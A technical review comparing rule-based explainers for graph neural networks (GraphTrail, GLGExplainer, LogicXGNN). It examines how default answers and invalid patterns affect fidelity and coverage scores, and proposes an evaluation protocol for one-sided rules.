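The second step matters a good deal. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, GraphTrail's formulas match the network on 72% of graphs, but on only 55% with randomly chosen trees. Always giving the network's more common answer would match it on at least 50%, so the random trees add at most 5 points.

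The fourth step can lose information even when it works as intended, because different neighbourhoods can have the same computation tree. For example, an atom in a ring of five identical atoms has the same tree as an atom in a ring of six. The network cannot distinguish the two rings, but a person looking for a five-atom ring will not find one in a molecule whose only ring has six atoms.

GLGExplainer (Azzolin et al., 2023) uses a local explainer to find the part of each graph that mattered most to the network. It groups these parts into clusters and builds formulas from the clusters. To make a formula readable, it shows one example from each cluster. Armgaan and colleagues found that these examples often represent their clusters badly. When they counted a cluster as present only if its example occurred in the graph, GLGExplainer's fidelity fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48%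 to 0% on BAMultiShapes, a set of artificial graphs. They did not report the same test for GraphTrail, although its fourth step also replaces each item in the formula with a single example.

LogicXGNN takes its patterns directly from the training graphs. For every node, Geng and colleagues record the shape of its surroundings and whether a few informative numbers in the network's last layer are high or low. Each combination that occurs becomes a condition that a graph can meet. The decision tree that provides LogicXGNN's two-sided rules uses these conditions to predict the network's answer. Other decision trees describe the conditions using features of the input, such as the types of atom in a pattern.

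### Fidelity on the patterns that people see

Armgaan and colleagues calculate GraphTrail's fidelity from the computation trees, before the fourth step. Geng and colleagues object that people who use the explanation see only the patterns. They propose data-grounded fidelity, which tests whether the patterns in a rule occur in each test graph. They count an answer as correct only if exactly one class's rule fires and the network predicts that class.

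They compared the three explainers on five datasets, with three runs on each. The two datasets not yet mentioned are NCI1 (molecules with or without anticancer activity) and IMDB (networks of actors who appear together in films). The table gives average fidelity, first for each method's internal concepts and then for the patterns.

| Dataset | GraphTrail: trees | GraphTrail: patterns | GLGExplainer: clusters | GLGExplainer: patterns | LogicXGNN: patterns |
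|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 84.7% | 79.8% | 57.5% | 31.1% | 82.7% |
| BBBP | 97.2% | 50.0% | 52.5% | no rules | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 73.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 39.0% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 68.7% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 9.6% | 73.8% |
| IMDB | 66.7% | 35.4% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 74.2% |

LogicXGNN leads GraphTrail by an average of 21 points, but the average is 11 points on the three datasets other than BBBP and IMDB. On BAMultiShapes, the lead is 3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of GraphTrail's score across runs.

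The two GraphTrail columns may not use the same scale. Armgaan and colleagues define fidelity as a plain share of graphs, while data-grounded fidelity gives the classes equal weight. On BBBP, the network seems to put about 77% of the molecules in one class, as shown below. If the 97.2% is a plain share, balanced fidelity must be between 94% and 98%, depending on which class contains the errors, so the difference in scale does not explain the fall to 50%.

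### One formula or two?

In an appendix to the LogicXGNN paper, Geng and colleagues write that one-sided rules make it "artificially easier" for GraphTrail to appear correct, because instances of the other class "are explained by default". They also complain that GraphTrail's rules only distinguish between the classes and do not describe each one.

The second complaint also applies to LogicXGNN, because its rules come from a decision tree that learns to tell the classes apart. *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version that also had descriptive rules, which list the combinations of conditions that occur in each class. The 2026 version keeps only the rules from the tree.

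The first complaint is harder to judge, because GraphTrail's stated goal is two-sided. Armgaan and colleagues set out to find one formula per class, so that for every graph the predicted class's formula is true and all the others are false, and they describe searching for each formula separately. But in their experiments they define fidelity as the share of graphs on which "the logical formula" matches the network's answer, and they discuss only one formula for each dataset. They do not explain how one formula gives an answer for two classes.

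The likely reason is that a second formula would be redundant. For exact formulas, this follows from the complementarity argument. The search in step 3 leads to the same result even when the formulas are inexact. For a class c, it minimises

errors + α × length,

where the errors are the graphs in class c on which the formula is false plus the graphs outside class c on which it is true, and α sets the penalty for length. Suppose f is a formula for class 1. Used as a formula for class 0, NOT f makes exactly the same errors and is only one operator longer. Unless α is large, a separate search for class 0 can't do much better than adding NOT to the formula for class 1.

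The error count also equals the number of graphs times (1 − plain fidelity with a default). GraphTrail therefore credits a formula for every graph in the other class on which the formula is false, both during the search and in the final score.

Geng and colleagues seem to be right that GraphTrail in practice gives one formula for two classes. But calling this a shortcut is a little unfair, since it follows from the goal Armgaan and colleagues set.

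### How did they score a non-match?

Geng and colleagues describe their scoring in two ways that cannot both apply to GraphTrail. They define a graph as wrong if no rule fires, but when discussing the results, they write that all class-0 instances are "trivially explained correctly" because they do not match GraphTrail's patterns.

If GraphTrail's rules are one-sided, its scores on three datasets imply that a non-match counted as the answer "class 0". One-sided rules can't have a balanced fidelity above 50% if a non-match counts as wrong, yet GraphTrail scores 79.8% on BAMultiShapes, 65.9% on Mutagenicity and 60.0% on NCI1. The simplest explanation is that the code reads a formula's value directly as a class, with true meaning 1 and false meaning 0. GraphTrail's 35.4% on IMDB is possible whether a non-match counts as wrong or as class 0.

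LogicXGNN's score is the same under both conventions because its rules come from a decision tree, so exactly one class's rule always fires. The choice affects only the other two explainers. GLGExplainer has rules for both classes, so by the published definition it loses a point whenever neither rule fires or both do. On IMDB, a default would raise its score from 0% to 50%, which is more than GraphTrail gets, if its rules never fire, but would change nothing if both rules always fire. The paper does not report which of these happens.

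This mixture of conventions may be older than LogicXGNN. When Armgaan and colleagues tested GLGExplainer's example patterns on BAMultiShapes, its fidelity was 0% in all three runs. An explainer with a default could hardly score 0%, because its default answer would be right for every unmatched graph in the default class. They therefore seem to have given GLGExplainer no default, but GraphTrail's single formula needs one to predict both classes.

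GraphTrail could also avoid the penalty for graphs on which no rule fires by stating its default as a rule. If it returned "IF f THEN class 1" and "IF NOT f THEN class 0", exactly one rule would fire on every graph. It would then meet Geng and colleagues' definition and keep its 65.9% on Mutagenicity, although the second rule would add no information.

### What the coverage figures add

Geng and colleagues also measured coverage and validity on Mutagenicity and BBBP, two of the three molecule datasets. Validity is the share of an explanation's patterns that occur in the data, in other words the share of grounded patterns. They define coverage for class c as

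|{x in class c : φ(x) is true}| / |class c|,

where φ(x) is true if the rules predict class c for x using only valid patterns. This is close to class coverage as defined earlier, except that it ignores ungrounded patterns and requires the final answer to be right.

| | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity: coverage of class 0 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 80.1% |
| Mutagenicity: coverage of class 1 | 75.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
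| Mutagenicity: valid patterns | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| BBBP: coverage of class 0 | no rules | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| BBBP: coverage of class 1 | no rules | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| BBBP: valid patterns | no rules | 0.0% | 100% |

GraphTrail's 0.0% coverage of class 0 on Mutagenicity shows that a default does not count as "predicting" class 0, a point the definition leaves open. The earlier formula for balanced fidelity with a default is (r + 1 − f)/2. With r at 78.5% and fidelity at 65.9%, it implies that the rule fires on about 47% of class 0, so the default is right on the other 53%. If coverage counted the default, it would therefore be about 53% for class 0. Geng and colleagues evidently included the default when they calculated fidelity but not when they calculated coverage.

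Without the default, GraphTrail's balanced fidelity on Mutagenicity would be about half of 78.5%, or 39%. The default adds 27 points, bringing the total to about 66%. An empty rule with the same default would score 50%, so GraphTrail's rule improves on having no rule by 16 points.

GraphTrail leads GLGExplainer by 27 points on fidelity, but GLGExplainer is slightly ahead, at 40.6% to 39.2%, when we average each explainer's coverage over the two classes. LogicXGNN's average is 81.3%. On this dataset, GraphTrail's lead over GLGExplainer seems to come almost entirely from the default answer, as Geng and colleagues suspected.

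Only rough bounds are possible for the other datasets, because the paper doesn't report coverage for them. With a balanced fidelity of 79.8%, GraphTrail's rule for BAMultiShapes must fire on at least 60% of class 1, even if it never fires on class 0. Without a default, it would therefore score between 30% and 50%. For NCI1, the range is 10% to 50%. On IMDB, if the score includes a default, the rule does worse than an empty one, which means it fires more often on class 0 than on class 1.

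Both papers use class 0 for mutagenic molecules in Mutagenicity, so GraphTrail has no coverage for the class that a chemist would probably most want explained. Armgaan and colleagues report that GraphTrail's formula for this dataset includes six of eight groups of atoms that chemists associate with mutagenicity. If the formula predicts class 1, these groups presumably count against class 1, perhaps through NOT, and the formula would recognise non-mutagenic molecules by the absence of these groups.

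### What GraphTrail answered on BBBP

BBBP appears to be the clearest example of an empty rule. None of GraphTrail's patterns occur in the data, its coverage is 0% for both classes, and its fidelity is 50.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00. Geng and colleagues also tried four types of network, and the better of the two competing explainers scored 50.00% on BBBP with all four.

But a rule whose patterns never occur may fire on every molecule or on none, because GraphTrail's formulas can contain NOT. For example, if pattern A does not exist, "the molecule does not contain pattern A" is true for every molecule. A rule that always fires also has a balanced fidelity of 50%, but unlike an empty rule, it gets this score with or without a default.

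Two other scores in the paper help here. Suppose an explanation gives the same answer for every molecule, and the network gives that answer for a share s of them. The explanation's precision is s for that class and counts as 0 for the other. If we weight the classes by size, the averages are

precision = s²

F-score = 2s²/(1 + s).

GraphTrail's weighted precision on BBBP is 59.12%, and its weighted F-score is 66.84%. Both give s = 76.9%, so GraphTrail's patterns seem to have given every molecule the same answer, which was the network's more common one.

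LogicXGNN's results suggest that class 1 is the more common answer. Its F-score on BBBP, weighted by class size, is 92%, while its balanced fidelity is only 85%, which suggests that it does better on the larger class. Its coverage is also much higher for class 1 than for class 0.

If this is right, GraphTrail was correct on every class-1 molecule and wrong on every class-0 molecule, the opposite of what Geng and colleagues describe. The formula for class 1 may have been true of every molecule because it required the absence of patterns that do not exist, in which case the default contributed nothing to the 50%. Or GraphTrail's formula may have described class 0, with class 1 as the default, in which case the entire 50% came from the default. Either way, the score doesn't show how the network tells the molecules apart.

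### The default and the invalid patterns

GraphTrail's score collapsed on BBBP because it lost information when it turned computation trees into patterns, not because its rules were one-sided. Measured on the trees, its formula matches the network 97% of the time. If that figure is the plain share of matching answers, it is about 20 points higher than always giving the more common answer would score.

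Geng and colleagues traced the problem to a bug. GraphTrail's code stores a tree's structure separately from its labels, such as the types of atom, and matches the two by their position in a list. The positions do not always match, so some labels end up on the wrong nodes. This can produce impossible molecules, such as one with a hydrogen atom in a ring. A comment in the code marks the function as incorrect. According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's authors acknowledged the bug and said they had redrawn the patterns in their paper by hand.

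A two-sided explainer with the same bug could fail just as badly. If it had a rule for each class, and each required a pattern that does not exist, neither rule would ever fire. It would score 0% under Geng and colleagues' definition, and the failure would be obvious. With a default, the same patterns score 50%, which can hide how bad they are.

| | BBBP | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail's formula, measured on trees | 97.2% | 73.9% |
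| GraphTrail's patterns, data-grounded fidelity | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Empty rule with a default, balanced fidelity | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GraphTrail's patterns, average class coverage | 0.0% | 39.2% |

On Mutagenicity, replacing trees with patterns lowers the score by only 8 points, although 38% of the patterns are invalid. Some of that loss could come from valid patterns that are more specific than the trees they replace, as with the rings of five and six atoms. Removing the default would lower the score by another 27 points. The default therefore matters more than the patterns on Mutagenicity, unlike on BBBP, where the patterns are the main problem.

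The GraphTrail team told Geng and colleagues that invalid patterns do not affect fidelity, because the team calculates fidelity from the trees. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it does not help someone who has only the patterns. Correcting the bug would also still leave class 0 of Mutagenicity without its own rule.

### How far to trust the comparison

High fidelity can also be uninformative when a network gives nearly every graph the same answer, because an empty rule with the right default would do about as well. This problem is separate from GraphTrail's own defaults. Armgaan and colleagues report 100% fidelity for GraphTrail on one type of network for BAMultiShapes, but that network is only 50% accurate. Geng and colleagues report 100% for LogicXGNN on two networks that are 47.5% accurate. Networks with such low accuracy on a two-class task may well give nearly every graph the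 same answer.

Some details of the comparison favour LogicXGNN. A graph can meet one of LogicXGNN's conditions either by containing an example pattern or by satisfying a more general rule about the atoms in the pattern, whereas GraphTrail and GLGExplainer need an exact match. Geng and colleagues also reported LogicXGNN's best results across several tree depths, but used the default settings for GraphTrail. They don't say whether they chose the depth on separate data.

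Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper's introduction says that none of GraphTrail's patterns for Mutagenicity are chemically valid, but the results report 61.9% validity. GraphTrail's fidelity on BAMultiShapes is 79.8% in one table, while another gives 72.0% as the higher of the two competing methods' scores for what appears to be the same network. LogicXGNN's average coverage should match its fidelity, because its patterns are all valid and its rules always give an answer. The two match on Mutagenicity, but on BBBP its average coverage is 73.0% and its fidelity is 85.3%, a difference the paper does not explain.

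On BBBP, LogicXGNN has rules for both classes, but they cover only 47.9% of class 0, the smaller class. This is also a weakness that its fidelity score doesn't show.

Researchers who developed competing methods have tested the earlier ones. Armgaan and colleagues could not reproduce GLGExplainer's published results, suspected that test data had leaked into one of its experiments, and say that its developers did not answer their email. GLGExplainer's developers did confirm to Geng and colleagues that results vary a lot between runs. Geng and colleagues also had to supply GLGExplainer with concepts that LogicXGNN had learned, because GLGExplainer needs outside knowledge of the domain.

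The GraphTrail team does not seem to have published a reply to the criticism of one-sided rules. Their reported comments address the invalid patterns and the variation between runs, not the default answer. The code for GraphTrail and LogicXGNN is public, so other researchers could check how the evaluation treats a graph that matches no rule and recalculate the scores without the default.

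## Does the absence of a pattern explain a prediction?

A one-sided explanation's only reason for a default answer is that no rule fired. Whether that reason is good enough depends partly on how much the reader has to work out from an ELSE clause, but mostly on whether the model itself defaults to one class.

### How long a negated rule can get

Take the two-part formula "refuse if (income is low AND debt is high) OR (the applicant has defaulted before AND offers no collateral)". An application avoids refusal if at least one condition fails in each part. Written as an OR of ANDs, the rule for granting needs four terms, where a term is a single AND of conditions:

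- income is not low AND no earlier default
- income is not low AND there is collateral
- debt is not high AND no earlier default
- debt is not high AND there is collateral

Each new pair of conditions doubles this number. The negation of

(x₁ AND y₁) OR (x₂ AND y₂) OR ... OR (xₙ AND yₙ)

needs 2ⁿ terms, which is 1,024 for n = 10.

Choosing different terms cannot avoid this. Consider the 2ⁿ instances in which exactly one condition of each pair holds. The original formula is false for all of them, so each must make some term of the negation true. Suppose one term were true for two of these instances. They differ on at least one pair, say with x₁ but not y₁ holding in one instance and y₁ but not x₁ in the other. The term therefore cannot mention x₁ or y₁, and it would stay true if both held. But the original formula would then also be true, which is a contradiction. Each instance therefore needs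 its own term, so the negation has at least 2ⁿ terms. An exact decision tree for ten pairs also needs at least 1,024 leaves for class 0, since every path to such a leaf is a term of the negation.

However, the length of the negation depends on its format. Written as an AND of ORs, the negation is no longer than the original: "(income is not low OR debt is not high) AND (no earlier default OR there is collateral)". An ELSE clause is shorthand for this version.

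The negation can also be short when the terms share conditions. Geng and colleagues give the true rule for class 1 of the artificial dataset BAMultiShapes as

(house AND wheel) OR (house AND grid) OR (wheel AND grid),

where each word stands for a small pattern of nodes in the graph. The rule is true if at least two of the three patterns are present, so its negation is true if at least two are missing. That also takes three terms, not eight. A rule for class 0 would cost no more here than the rule for class 1.

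The exponential growth is a good reason not to demand an exact second rule in every case, but an approximate one can still be useful. Real applications will not be spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations, so a few terms might describe most of them.

### Explaining a single default answer

An applicant who got a loan does not need all 1,024 terms. One failed condition from each pair is enough, which makes ten conditions.

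Marques-Silva distinguishes "Why?" explanations from "Why not?" explanations. A "Why?" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. A "Why not?" explanation is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the prediction to change. Suppose the bank's model exactly follows the ten-pair formula. One applicant meets both conditions of one pair and one condition of each of the other pairs, so the model refuses the loan. Another applicant meets exactly one condition of every pair, so the model grants it.

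| | Refused applicant | Granted applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions needed to answer "Why?" | 2 | 10 |
| Changes needed to get the other answer | 1 | 1 |

The refused applicant's explanation has two conditions no matter how many pairs there are, while the granted applicant's gets longer with every added pair. "Why not refused?" has ten different short answers, such as "you would have been refused if your debt had been high", but none of them alone explains why the loan was granted.

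A default answer in a decision list can often be explained with fewer conditions than the list suggests. In the dolphin example, the four animals that reach the default have no gills, few teeth and a length of 3 or 5. Going down the list gives three failed conditions. But the teeth rule would also have answered "dolphin", so the lack of gills and the length are enough to explain the answer. Marques-Silva warns that explanations from decision trees, lists and sets can all contain any amount of redundancy, even though researchers usually call these models interpretable.

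These short explanations are only as accurate as the rules. The original loan rule missed 10 refusals, so in those cases we would be explaining the approval of a loan that the model refused.

### Two rules that amount to one

Adding a rule for the second class does not necessarily add a second explanation. Geng and colleagues introduce LogicXGNN with five small graphs and a condition p₃, which is true if the graph contains a node with exactly two edges. Their method returns two rules:

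- IF NOT p₃ THEN class 0
- IF p₃ THEN class 1.

This is a one-sided rule with its default written out. Geng and colleagues translate the first rule into the statement that no node has exactly two edges. The content is the same, though it sounds more like a description of class 0.

Their printed rules for BBBP, the dataset on the blood-brain barrier, are less obvious. There are six terms for class 0 and two for class 1, and the terms for class 1 are

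(NOT p₃₈ AND NOT p₅ AND NOT p₃₁) OR (p₃₈ AND NOT p₆₁ AND NOT p₂₀).

The first term contains only absent patterns, and the second has one present pattern and two absent ones. Two pairs of terms for class 0 differ only in a condition that does not affect the answer. Once we merge each pair, the whole explanation fits in a small table.

| Pattern p₃₈ | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | p₅ or p₃₁ is present | Neither is present |
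| Present | p₆₁ or p₂₀ is present | Neither is present |

So p₃₈ determines which patterns count as evidence for class 0, and a molecule belongs to class 1 if it has none of that evidence. Nothing in the rules counts as evidence for class 1 in its own right. Yet LogicXGNN's coverage of class 1 on BBBP is 98.16%. (That figure is an average over three runs, and the paper does not state whether it includes these particular rules.)

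The coverage is high because Geng and colleagues' definition includes both the presence and the absence of valid patterns, so a molecule that lacks certain patterns also counts as covered. Writing a default as a rule can therefore raise coverage as well as fidelity.

High coverage also does not make the class-1 rule strong evidence. LogicXGNN's rules always give exactly one answer, and its coverage of class 0 is 47.86%, so the class-1 rule must also fire on the other 52.14% of class 0. It therefore fires only about 1.9 times as often on class 1 as on class 0. The class-0 rule fires 26 times as often on its own class as on the other one. In general, if rules fire at rate r on their own class and f on the other, then silence is

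(1 − f) / (1 − r)

times as common in the default class as in the class with rules. This ratio is large only if r is close to 1. Finding a pattern can be strong evidence even if the pattern is fairly rare in its class, but not finding it means little unless nearly every member of that class has it.

If a pattern never occurs in the data, its absence is not evidence for either class, because it is absent from both. Geng and colleagues raise this objection to GraphTrail's invalid patterns. It is a better objection than the one about one-sidedness, since their own rules also rely on absence.

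Some reliance on absence is unavoidable. A decision tree that tests for patterns must have a leaf for graphs that contain none of them, and that leaf must predict one of the classes. The rules that Geng and colleagues print for four datasets all include a term for such graphs.

| Dataset | Class of a graph with none of the patterns tested | Patterns that must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 1 | 3 |
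| Mutagenicity | 1 (not mutagenic) | 2 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0 | 5 |
| IMDB | 0 | 10 |

An all-absent term therefore does not prove that the second rule is empty. The paper reports coverage only for whole classes, so we can't tell how many members of the class satisfy this term. The term is also correct on BAMultiShapes, where a graph with none of the three patterns belongs to class 0.

### When the model has a default of its own

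If a model uses evidence for only one class, a one-sided rule describes it better than two positive rules would. A two-class network typically adds up evidence for and against class 1, plus a constant called a bias term, and returns class 1 if the total is high enough. When an input has no evidence either way, the constant determines the class. Every network of this kind has such a default, so whether a one-sided rule suits it depends on whether it uses evidence for both classes on other inputs.

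Researchers often evaluate explainers for graph networks by planting a pattern, or motif, in each artificial graph and checking whether the explainer finds it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) examined this method in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, one pitfall is that a network may return class 0 by default and class 1 only if it finds motif B. If class-0 graphs contain motif A, an explainer that fails to find A looks bad, although the network never used A.

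*DT+GNN* (Müller et al., 2022) describes a graph network that works this way. Each node is in one of a few possible states, and the researchers make the trained network readable by replacing every internal function with a decision tree, which they then prune. On BA-2Motifs, a dataset in which every graph contains either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, the network is 100% accurate. Its last tree returns "house" if at least five nodes are in a state that marks them as part of a house, and "cycle" otherwise, so the network has learned to recognize houses and identifies cycles only by the absence of a house.

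Suppose an explainer produces a second rule for this network: IF the graph contains the planted cycle THEN "cycle". This rule would match the network on every graph in the dataset and describe the class correctly, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the network. The one-sided rule, with its ELSE, is the faithful one. Fidelity doesn't distinguish between the two rules because every graph without a house has a cycle.

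Explanations that highlight parts of the input work poorly for such a default. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues also calculated how important each node was to the answer. For houses, all five nodes of the house scored highly, but for cycles only one node of the cycle did. They argue that nothing in the input should be important when the answer comes from a bias term, because the network used nothing in the input to reach it.

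The same problem appears in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022). In one of their datasets, graphs in class 1 contain both a grid and a house, while graphs in class 0 contain only one of the two. For class 1, explanations that highlighted the grid and the house also tended to reflect what affected the network's answer. For class 0, explanations that highlighted the grid or the house reflected it poorly. This makes sense, because a graph with only a house is in class 0 for lack of a grid, and a heat map cannot highlight a missing grid. Longa and colleagues conclude that a network may predict one class because it finds no evidence for the other.

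We cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a network has a default. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three types of network on four artificial datasets, including one where the task is to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle. Every network was 100% accurate. But on three of the datasets, the average number of edges per node also separates the classes perfectly. It is exactly 2 in every graph with a cycle and 2.08 in every graph with a house.

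Fontanesi and colleagues checked which nodes each network relied on by comparing importance scores with two possible answers: the nodes in the motif, or the nodes with more than three edges. They used a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For one type of network, a recursive one, agreement on the house-and-cycle data rose from about 0.77 with the motif to 1.0 with the well-connected nodes. For another, with the same method of scoring importance, it fell from 1.0 to 0.41. So one network apparently counted edges and the other looked for motifs, although they gave identical answers. (The results for the other datasets are less clear-cut. On the data with grids and houses, one method of scoring importance favoured the well-connected nodes for all three networks.)

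Asking which class is the default hardly makes sense for the network that counts edges. "House if the average is above 2.04" and "cycle if the average is at most 2.04" are the same test, and neither class is defined by something missing. A one-sided rule explains both answers equally well here.

### Interventions that would reveal a default

We can test whether the absence of a pattern explains a prediction by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Suppose class-0 graphs usually contain pattern A and class-1 graphs usually contain pattern B. We can remove either pattern, add either one, or give the model a graph with neither. A model that uses only B should respond differently from one that uses both.

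| Graph contains | Model looks only for B | Model uses both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Class 0 | Class 0 |
| Neither | Class 0, with the same confidence | Less confident of class 0, or class 1 |
| B only | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Both | Class 1, with the same confidence | Less confident of class 1, or class 0 |

Removing A and checking whether the prediction changes is not a sufficient test, because a model that already leans towards class 0 may still predict it without A, even if A had made the model more confident. The graph with both patterns is a useful extra test because, if the model uses A at all, A should make it harder for B to change the prediction.

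*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind on a network trained on MUTAG, a dataset of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. Wang and Shen's explainer generates graphs that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. The graphs for the mutagenic class contained many NO₂ groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). The graphs for the other class had no obvious pattern. To test whether the network's predictions depended on NO₂ groups, Wang and Shen generated 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attached five groups of three nodes to each. They varied how many of the five were NO₂ groups and made the rest random.

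| NO₂ groups | Graphs classified as mutagenic (of 1,000) | Average probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2% |
| 1 | 35 | 3% |
| 2 | 83 | 8% |
| 3 | 242 | 24% |
| 4 | 604 | 60% |
| 5 | 929 | 93% |

Wang and Shen conclude that the network answers "non-mutagenic" unless it finds enough evidence that the molecule is mutagenic. Their results also show that a one-sided rule could still be false. "IF the molecule contains NO₂ THEN mutagenic" would fail for most of these graphs, since it takes about four groups to change the network's answer.

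The experiment is good evidence that NO₂ matters, but weaker evidence of a default. Each added NO₂ group replaces a random group, whose atoms may have counted as evidence for "non-mutagenic". A stricter test would replace the random groups with something known to have no effect. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues also say that every molecule in MUTAG contains NO₂, and that several papers confuse this dataset with the larger Mutagenicity. Wang and Shen seem to have used the original MUTAG, since they report an average of about 18 nodes per graph, while the average in Mutagenicity is about 30. If so, the network saw no graphs without NO₂ in training, and its answer on such a graph may reveal little about how it classifies real molecules.

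Wang and Shen also found that networks usually assign completely random graphs to the negative class. The network trained on MUTAG gave that class an average probability of 93%, and a network that checks whether the colours in a graph are consistent gave "inconsistent" an average of 98%. But a single wrong colour makes a graph inconsistent, so the second network was right to classify nearly all random graphs that way.

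*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that Faber and colleagues had raised related objections to tests that remove part of a graph. Removal can produce graphs unlike the training data. It can also miss a pattern that matters. If either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the prediction. We would have to remove both before concluding that the class is a default.

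A carefully chosen new input can avoid some of these problems. *Graph Classification with GNNs* (2024) considers a network that separates graphs in which an orange, a blue and a green node are connected from graphs that contain only fragments of this pattern. The test is a graph that contains all three nodes but does not connect them. If the network puts this graph in the first class, it was detecting the three colours. If the network puts it in the second, it was detecting the connection, and the only reason for its answer is that the full pattern is missing.

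Researchers can also use existing explainers to look for evidence against a prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that GNNExplainer, which finds the parts of a graph that support a prediction, cannot distinguish evidence against a class from irrelevant parts. With two classes, researchers can fix this by running GNNExplainer on the other class, so that it keeps the evidence against the original prediction. The demonstration used only four training graphs and one test graph. The method also can only highlight parts that are present in the graph, so it can find evidence against a default answer but cannot display a missing pattern.

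Even if a model has a default, the explainer's default may be the wrong one. GraphTrail's rule for Mutagenicity describes the non-mutagenic class. If the network detects signs that a molecule is mutagenic, the natural one-sided rule would describe the mutagenic class. LogicXGNN's printed rules suggest this, because every term for "mutagenic" requires at least one pattern to be present, while a molecule without p₂ and p₂₀ is non-mutagenic whatever else it contains. GraphTrail can express the same logic in a rule for the non-mutagenic class by using NOT. The class without a rule is then the one whose signs the network detects, so we cannot identify the model's default from the explainer's. We cannot identify it from class size either, although RIPPER uses class size to choose which class goes without rules.

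### Using rules about what is missing

A default can be faithful to the model and still be hard for people to use. Geng and colleagues did not test their rules on people. They argue that judging explanations in biochemistry takes experts, who are hard to recruit in large numbers, and that lay people may find a false explanation clear. They add that results depend heavily on the participants and the study design. These are good reasons not to ask lay people whether a rule about molecules is convincing, but they matter less for testing whether people can apply a negated rule, since researchers could use familiar objects with known answers.

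Lakkaraju and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues ran user studies on closely related questions, but neither group compared an ELSE clause with the same condition written out using NOT, or with a positive rule for the second class.

One such study might not settle the matter either. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes two experiments in which the same group of experts used explanations to look for credit card fraud. One found that explanations improved the results and the other found no significant difference, although the set-ups differed only slightly.

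A pattern's presence is also easier for a reader to check than its absence. An explainer can highlight the atoms that form the pattern, but the reader has to search the whole molecule to confirm that the pattern is missing. Geng and colleagues allowed their software up to ten minutes per graph to search for the patterns of the competing explainers, and a few graphs reached that limit.

A single LogicXGNN condition can be complicated. Geng and colleagues print one from BBBP, p₃₆, in full. It concerns atoms whose surroundings have a particular shape, and it is true in either of two cases. In the first, a certain position in the shape has exactly one oxygen atom, and at least one of four bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position has no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen. To confirm "NOT p₃₆" by hand, a chemist would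 have to find every atom with surroundings of that shape and rule out both cases for each one.

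## How to detect and penalise one-sided rules

Anyone who has an explainer's rules, the model's predictions and a test set can work out how much of a score comes from a default answer. The following protocol has seven steps:

1. Before scoring, decide what silence means, and apply the decision to every explainer.
2. For each class that the model predicts, publish the number of instances on which only the class-1 rules fire, only the class-0 rules fire, neither fires and both fire.
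3. Report the coverage of each class together with the precision of its rules, and give the lower class coverage beside the mean.
4. Score an empty rule, and rules about a pattern that never occurs, as if they were competing explainers.
5. Make the other class the target, run the explainer again and compare the results.
6. Remove patterns that are absent from the data and rescore.
7. Check whether the rule for one class merely negates the rule for the other, and count the length of the default when written out.

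Dembinsky and colleagues point out that explainable AI has no standard evaluation protocol, but parts of this one come from published work. Geng and colleagues define a score for each of the four firing outcomes, report coverage by class and leave out patterns that do not occur in the data. Müller and colleagues measure how often rules for different classes fire together. Several papers use deliberately bad explanations as baselines. The lower of the two class coverages, the impossible-pattern rules, the target swap and step 7 are new proposals and still need testing on real explainers.

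### Fixing what silence means

When a rule gives no answer for an instance, evaluators can count that as the default answer, a wrong answer or missing data. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) treats some failures as missing data, and reports "NA" when an explainer produces an explanation that applies to no instance. This is more informative than a score of 0% or 50%, but an average over datasets then leaves out the explainer's worst results, so the number of NAs should be reported beside the average.

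Scores copied from an earlier paper keep that paper's convention for scoring cases where no rule fires. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeX, which gives each rule a list of numbers, adds up the lists for the rules that fire, and passes the total through the network's own final layers. If no rule fires, the total is zero and the answer depends only on constants in those layers, so TreeX has a built-in default. The paper compares TreeX's 74.2% agreement with the network on NCI1 to the 9.6% that Geng and colleagues reported for GLGExplainer, which gets no credit when none of its rules fires.

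They call the two measures equivalent, but theirs is the unweighted share of matching answers, while Geng and colleagues weight the classes. The weights should matter little on NCI1, where the classes are almost equal in size. The default answer could matter more, but the comparison omits the number of graphs on which no TreeX rule fires.

The safest approach is to score every explainer twice, once with the same default answer for all of them, such as the model's most common answer in the training data, and once with instances on which no rule fires counted as wrong. Instances on which both rules fire should also be handled the same way for every explainer, so if one may use a tie-break, the others should have one too.

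### Counting firings

In the example with 1,000 instances, the earlier table contains every count for step 2 except the outcome "both", which is 0 for each explainer. Step 3 gives the following results.

| Explainer | Class-1 coverage | Class-0 coverage | Mean | Lower | Class-1 precision | Class-0 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 89% | no rule |
| Two-sided | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 93% | 91% |

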